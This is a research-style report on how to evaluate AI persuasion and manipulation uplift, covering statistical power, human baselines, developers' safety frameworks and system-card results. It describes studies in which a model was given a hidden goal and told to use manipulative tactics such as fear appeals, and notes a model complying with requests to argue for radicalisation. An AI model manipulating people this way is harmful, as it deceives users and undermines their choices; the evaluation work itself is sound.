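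In the follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank when measured as a difference but grew when measured as a ratio. Between five and ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference therefore fell from 5.6 points to 1.5, while the ratio rose from 1.8 to nearly 5. A writer could make the same results look alarming by quoting the later ratio, or reassuring by quoting the later difference. The later ratio deserves little weight because 0.4 points is so close to zero. Mixing the two dates is the worst choice, because it compares the AI's immediate effect with the humans' remaining one and gives a ratio of 32.

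The average uplift shrinks in proportion to the share of professionals who already use AI. If half of the relevant actors already use an equally good system, a 6-point uplift over unaided people falls to an average of 3 points.

### How many conversations a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a given size at the usual 5% level, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

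Detecting a 2-point difference in average attitude, with the 20-point standard deviation assumed above, takes about 1,570 conversations with the AI and 1,570 with people. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many. For the same reason, the retailers in Lewis and Rao's experiments could not tell whether their advertising made a profit or a loss.

The formula assumes that every conversation is independent, and conversations with the same canvasser are not. If persuaders' true effects have a standard deviation of τ points, the human average has this variance:

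variance of the human average = 20² / (number of conversations) + τ² / (number of persuaders)

More conversations shrink only the first term. The same correction can be made by dividing the number of human conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of conversations per persuader and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between persuaders. With τ at 2 points, ρ is about 0.01, so 1,000 conversations spread over 20 persuaders are equivalent to about 670 independent ones. With τ at 0.7, they are equivalent to about 940.

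The table gives the conversations needed in each group to detect a 2-point difference.

| Human persuaders | τ = 0.7 points | τ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,940 | impossible |
| 10 | 1,740 | 7,300 |
| 20 | 1,650 | 2,580 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 1,860 |

With five persuaders who differ by 2 points, no number of conversations is enough, because the error from which five happened to take part is already too large. The figures for five and ten persuaders are also somewhat optimistic, since so few people give a poor estimate of how much persuaders vary. Persuaders seem to differ little in text chat, but the evaluator won't know τ in advance for phone calls or long romance scams, so recruiting more persuaders is the safer choice.

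The two groups can differ in size. A canvasser paid £140 an hour costs about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, while the participant's time costs under £3. With 20 persuaders and τ at 0.7, a study with 1,000 human conversations and 4,700 AI ones detects a 2-point difference as reliably as one with 1,650 of each, and costs less in wages.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the panel, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per human group, and did not calculate a sample size in advance. On the assumptions above, a comparison of two groups of 1,000 can reliably detect differences of about 2.5 points. That is ample for leads of 4 to 8 points, but less adequate for the tie between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI, where the interval includes leads of more than 1.5 points for either side.

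### When the conclusion flips

An evaluator can show how much the uplift estimate depends on the baseline by changing the baseline and recalculating. The table does this for the minimum-wage result, holding the AI effect at 13.6 points. It applies two plausible tests, an uplift of at least 5 points and an AI effect at least double the human one.

| Human baseline | Human effect | Difference | Ratio | At least 5 points? | At least double? |
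|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, lower limit | 4.4 | 9.2 | 3.1 | yes | yes |
| Reweighted | 5.9 | 7.7 | 2.3 | yes | yes |
| Scaled down in line with immigration | 6.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 | yes | borderline |
| As first measured | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 | no | no |
| As first measured, with half of campaigns already using an equally good chatbot | 11.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | no | no |
| As first measured, upper limit | 12.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | no | no |

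The AI is ahead in every row, so the best estimate is still that it beats the advertisement. With the original standard errors, the lead has to exceed about 3.4 points to be clearly more than chance, so the human effect must be below about 10.2 points.

The stronger claims fail at smaller human effects. The uplift drops below 5 points once the human effect passes 8.6, and the AI's effect is less than double the human one once that passes 6.8. Both thresholds fall between the reweighted estimate of 5.9 and the original 9.7, so anyone who accepts either claim is relying on the reweighting. They would do better to pay for a new human group than for more chatbot conversations.

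## Judging an uplift claim in a dangerous-capability evaluation

In the minimum-wage comparison, the verdict depended on both the threshold and the human baseline. AI developers set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which define when a model needs extra safeguards. The thresholds for persuasion, where they exist, are vague and don't specify how skilled the people in the baseline should be.

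### What the frameworks ask for

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four dangers, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework graded each from "low" to "critical". One of the company's tests of its o1 model compared the model's replies with those people had posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Raters judged how persuasive each reply seemed, and the score was the chance that a random reply from the model would be rated above a random human one. Forum users are a human baseline, but a weak one for judging what a model would add to a professional campaign. The ratings also measure how persuasive a reply seems, which may differ from how much it changes people's minds.

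The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list of tracked dangers to three and left out persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI presumably judged that persuasion failed at least one of these criteria. The word "novel" implies a baseline, because a harm is new only in comparison with what people could do before, but it doesn't specify which people.

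OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, none of which requires measuring uplift. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework and noted that similar frameworks at other laboratories also lacked it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no persuasion threshold at that point, so it had no baseline to specify.

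OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an upcoming model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. There is no public sign that OpenAI has added persuasion back to the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI". This definition excludes generative AI from the baseline but does not specify the people, who could be a few volunteers with leaflets or a political party with its own pollsters. The threshold also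 does not quantify "substantially".

The European Union's AI Act and voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its results, according to Akbulut and colleagues. The Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. Saying that a system caused harm means comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, but the Act's wording doesn't settle whether a human manipulator would have done the same harm.

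### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest account of how a developer tests for manipulation. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three fields (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, or to pursue the goal without inventing facts or deceiving anyone.

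In the policy studies, people discussed national issues such as live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided imaginary savings between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the groups, funds and supplements.

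The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed side" covers people who began on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" covers those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Money" is the share who committed some of their bonus. The odds ratio is for the AI told to manipulate, relative to the cards, with 95% intervals in brackets.

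| Field and outcome | Cards | AI given only the goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, changed side | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) |
| Policy, money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) |
| Finance, changed side | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.4 (2.6 to 4.5) |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.8 (3.7 to 6.2) |
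| Finance, money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.5 (1.3 to 1.8) |
| Health, changed side | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) |
| Health, money | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) |

The AI also got more people to sign the policy petition than the cards did (39–40%, compared with 34%), but it made no clear difference to how many asked for financial or health advice.

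The share of people who changed sides on finance rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double. The odds ratio is 3.4 because odds grow faster than percentages, so it can be misread as the AI changing more than three times as many minds.

Much of the contrast between the AI's apparent strength in finance and weakness in health comes from the cards, which strengthened 58% of views in health and only 17% in finance. The AI told to manipulate strengthened more views in health (59%) than in finance (49%), yet its odds ratio was far lower in health. The health cards claimed to be reviews by people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions, and the researchers suggest that the reviews may have been more appealing. The model may also have performed worse in health, where participants found it less helpful and more repetitive, possibly because of its safeguards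 on medical topics.

Outcomes in India clearly differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British result is a poor guide to what the same model would do in an Indian election.

Since the cards work like a leaflet, an evaluator needs a second measurement to estimate uplift over a skilled human:

E(AI) − E(human) = [E(AI) − E(cards)] − [E(human) − E(cards)]

The nine studies compared the AI with cards, but not with a human persuader. In finance, the AI told to manipulate changed 65% of minds, 30 percentage points more than the cards did. If a good salesman would have changed 55% in the same conversation, the AI's uplift would be 10 points. If he would have changed 70%, it would be −5 points. The studies' results are consistent with either figure.

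### What recent system cards report

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card or safety report when they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller test with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a model told to persuade and 189 saw cards. The model beat the cards on most measures, but DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the threshold and showed "no significant uplift versus prior models", meaning Gemini 2.5 Pro.

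Even a test with 421 people talking to each model can't show that two models are equally persuasive, because it would reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more in the share who change their minds.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, reports a highest odds ratio for belief change of 3.6, the same as for the earlier model. DeepMind concluded that the new model was below its alert threshold, a lower level meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Neither document gives the odds ratio that would trigger the alert in its text, so an outsider can't tell whether 3.6 was close to the threshold.

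xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the three dual-use capabilities it assesses. OpenAI's framework no longer requires a comparable test, so coverage depends on the developer. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That matters here because the company chooses the comparator, the alert level and the moment to test.

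### Two errors and a rule for deciding

A weak baseline can cause a false alarm, and a developer may then restrict a model that adds little to persuasion. Those restrictions hinder legitimate users, such as a health agency that wants to answer parents' questions about vaccines.

A baseline that is too strong, such as champion debaters when the likely user is a lone amateur, can hide a real danger. The developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

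A decision based only on the best estimate ignores both risks. A safer rule uses the whole range of uplift that the evidence allows:

1. List the human baselines that someone could reasonably defend for the actor in question.
2. Calculate the uplift and its 95% interval for each.
3. Take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit as the full range.
4. If the full range is above the threshold, treat the threshold as reached. If it is below, treat it as not reached. If it includes the threshold, add safeguards for now and improve the weakest measurement.

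Google DeepMind has a similar policy. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

Suppose a framework required safeguards once a model moved average attitudes 5 points further than professional canvassers do. This threshold is invented, since no developer has published one. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which provides the best human data available, the AI's lead over canvassers was 5.9 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.5. The best estimate is above the threshold, but the interval includes values below it.

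The canvassers were also unpractised, so the table shows what the results would be if practice had helped them as much as coaching helped the debaters (1.0 point, or 2.5 at the top of the interval). The last column treats the interval as a statement of probability, a rough but common shortcut.

| Human baseline | Uplift | 95% interval | Chance that uplift exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers as tested | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 | 86% |
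| Canvassers who gain 1.0 point from practice | 4.9 | 3.3 to 6.5 | 45% |
| Canvassers who gain 2.5 points from practice | 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.0 | 2.5% |

The full range runs from 1.8 to 7.5 points, so the rule calls for safeguards and more research. Repeating the same study would be a slow way to settle the question, because just raising the lower limit from 4.3 to 5 would take about three times as much data, assuming the estimate stayed at 5.9. Testing a new group of canvassers with proper practice would be more useful, because the three rows differ only in how much canvassers benefit from practice.

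How much doubt to tolerate depends on what each error costs. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of being over the threshold is greater than:

F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever that chance is above 10%. It is above 10% in the first two rows but not in the third. An evaluator who considers the three rows equally likely gets an average of about 45%, so the safeguards are still justified.

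If evaluators wait to judge a model safe until the 95% interval for its uplift lies wholly below the threshold, they will treat it as dangerous even when the chance that it exceeds the threshold is only 2.5%. That makes sense only if a missed danger is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. This may be reasonable for a pandemic weapon, but it is harder to defend for a shift of a few points in opinion on a tax proposal.

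Developers don't test every version of a model, so the alert has to go off before the threshold itself. According to Google DeepMind, if a model stays below the alert level, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical one. A sensible alert level would be:

alert level = threshold − expected gain before the next test − margin for error

With a threshold of 5 points, an expected gain of 1 and a margin of 1.6, the alert should go off at a measured uplift of 2.4.

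### Whether uplift is the right thing to test

Withholding a model can prevent only the harm it adds beyond what humans would have done without it, which is a reason to judge it by uplift rather than total effect. Some people prefer total effect because a person talked out of their savings has lost them whether or not a human swindler would have succeeded too, and because measuring it requires no argument about whom to compare the model with.

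Total effect works well as a first screen. As long as human persuasion doesn't backfire, uplift can't be larger than the AI's total effect. If a model moves people by 3 points against a neutral control, its uplift is at most 3, and an evaluator with a 5-point threshold can rule out danger without human persuaders. A comparison with one-sided cards is unsuitable as a first screen, because the AI's lead over the cards could fall below the threshold while its total effect is above it. The evaluator would then miss the danger to people whom nobody else would have tried to persuade.

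Others would test what a model tends to do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, measured whether models comply with requests to argue for things such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A test of persuasive power alone would miss this difference, which matters a great deal to a would-be recruiter who lacks the skill to get round safeguards, but less to one who has it or can switch to a model that refuses less often.

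Akbulut and colleagues give two more reasons to measure a model's tendency to manipulate. Developers can observe this tendency reliably before release, and manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. But their results show that measuring the tendency can't replace measuring the effect on people. In the policy conversations, asking the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its messages containing one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who changed sides was similar, at 49% with the request and 46% without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though this was only a correlation.

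Tendency is also hard to score. The researchers' AI judge was right on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a harder set.

When the baseline rises with each release, sampling error can hide real gains, which worsens the "ratcheting" in the earlier example of five models that each added a point. Suppose each new model raises the share of people who change their minds by 4 percentage points, and the developer compares it with its predecessor using 421 people for each model. The test would miss any one gain about four times in five. After four releases the total gain would be 16 points, but the developer could have honestly reported each time that it found no significant uplift over the previous model.

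The same thing can happen between companies. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model that has reached a threshold is safe enough to release, it may take other companies' models into account. Under its framework, the added risk of another release is probably low if a rival's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single company, since holding back one of several equal models prevents little harm. But if every company reasons this way, the total danger keeps growing even though each release adds almost no risk.

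DeepMind's threshold would still reveal the growth, because "without generative AI" means the same thing for every release. Its cards also compare each model with people who had no AI, so the two odds ratios of 3.6 are informative. The comparison stays fair only if the cards and the kind of participants also stay the same. Developers should report uplift over both the previous model and the fixed baseline, and a regulator responsible for the whole market should give more weight to uplift over the fixed baseline.

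### Questions to ask of an uplift claim

1. Who is the actor, and what would they have done without the AI system?
2. Do the human persuaders match that alternative in skill, preparation, pay and tools?
3. Did the researchers measure the AI and the humans on the same people, at the same time and against the same control? If they borrowed the human effect, what did they do about the differences?
4. What did the control group see, and could it have persuaded them?
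5. Did the researchers measure a change in belief or behaviour, or only a rating, and how long afterwards?
6. How hard did the evaluators try to get the model's best performance, including with its refusals bypassed?
7. Did the developer state the threshold as a number before seeing the results?
8. Does the full range of uplift, across every defensible baseline, fall on one side of that threshold?
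9. How much has changed since a fixed baseline, and not just since the previous model?
10. How many people could the actor reach, and at what cost?
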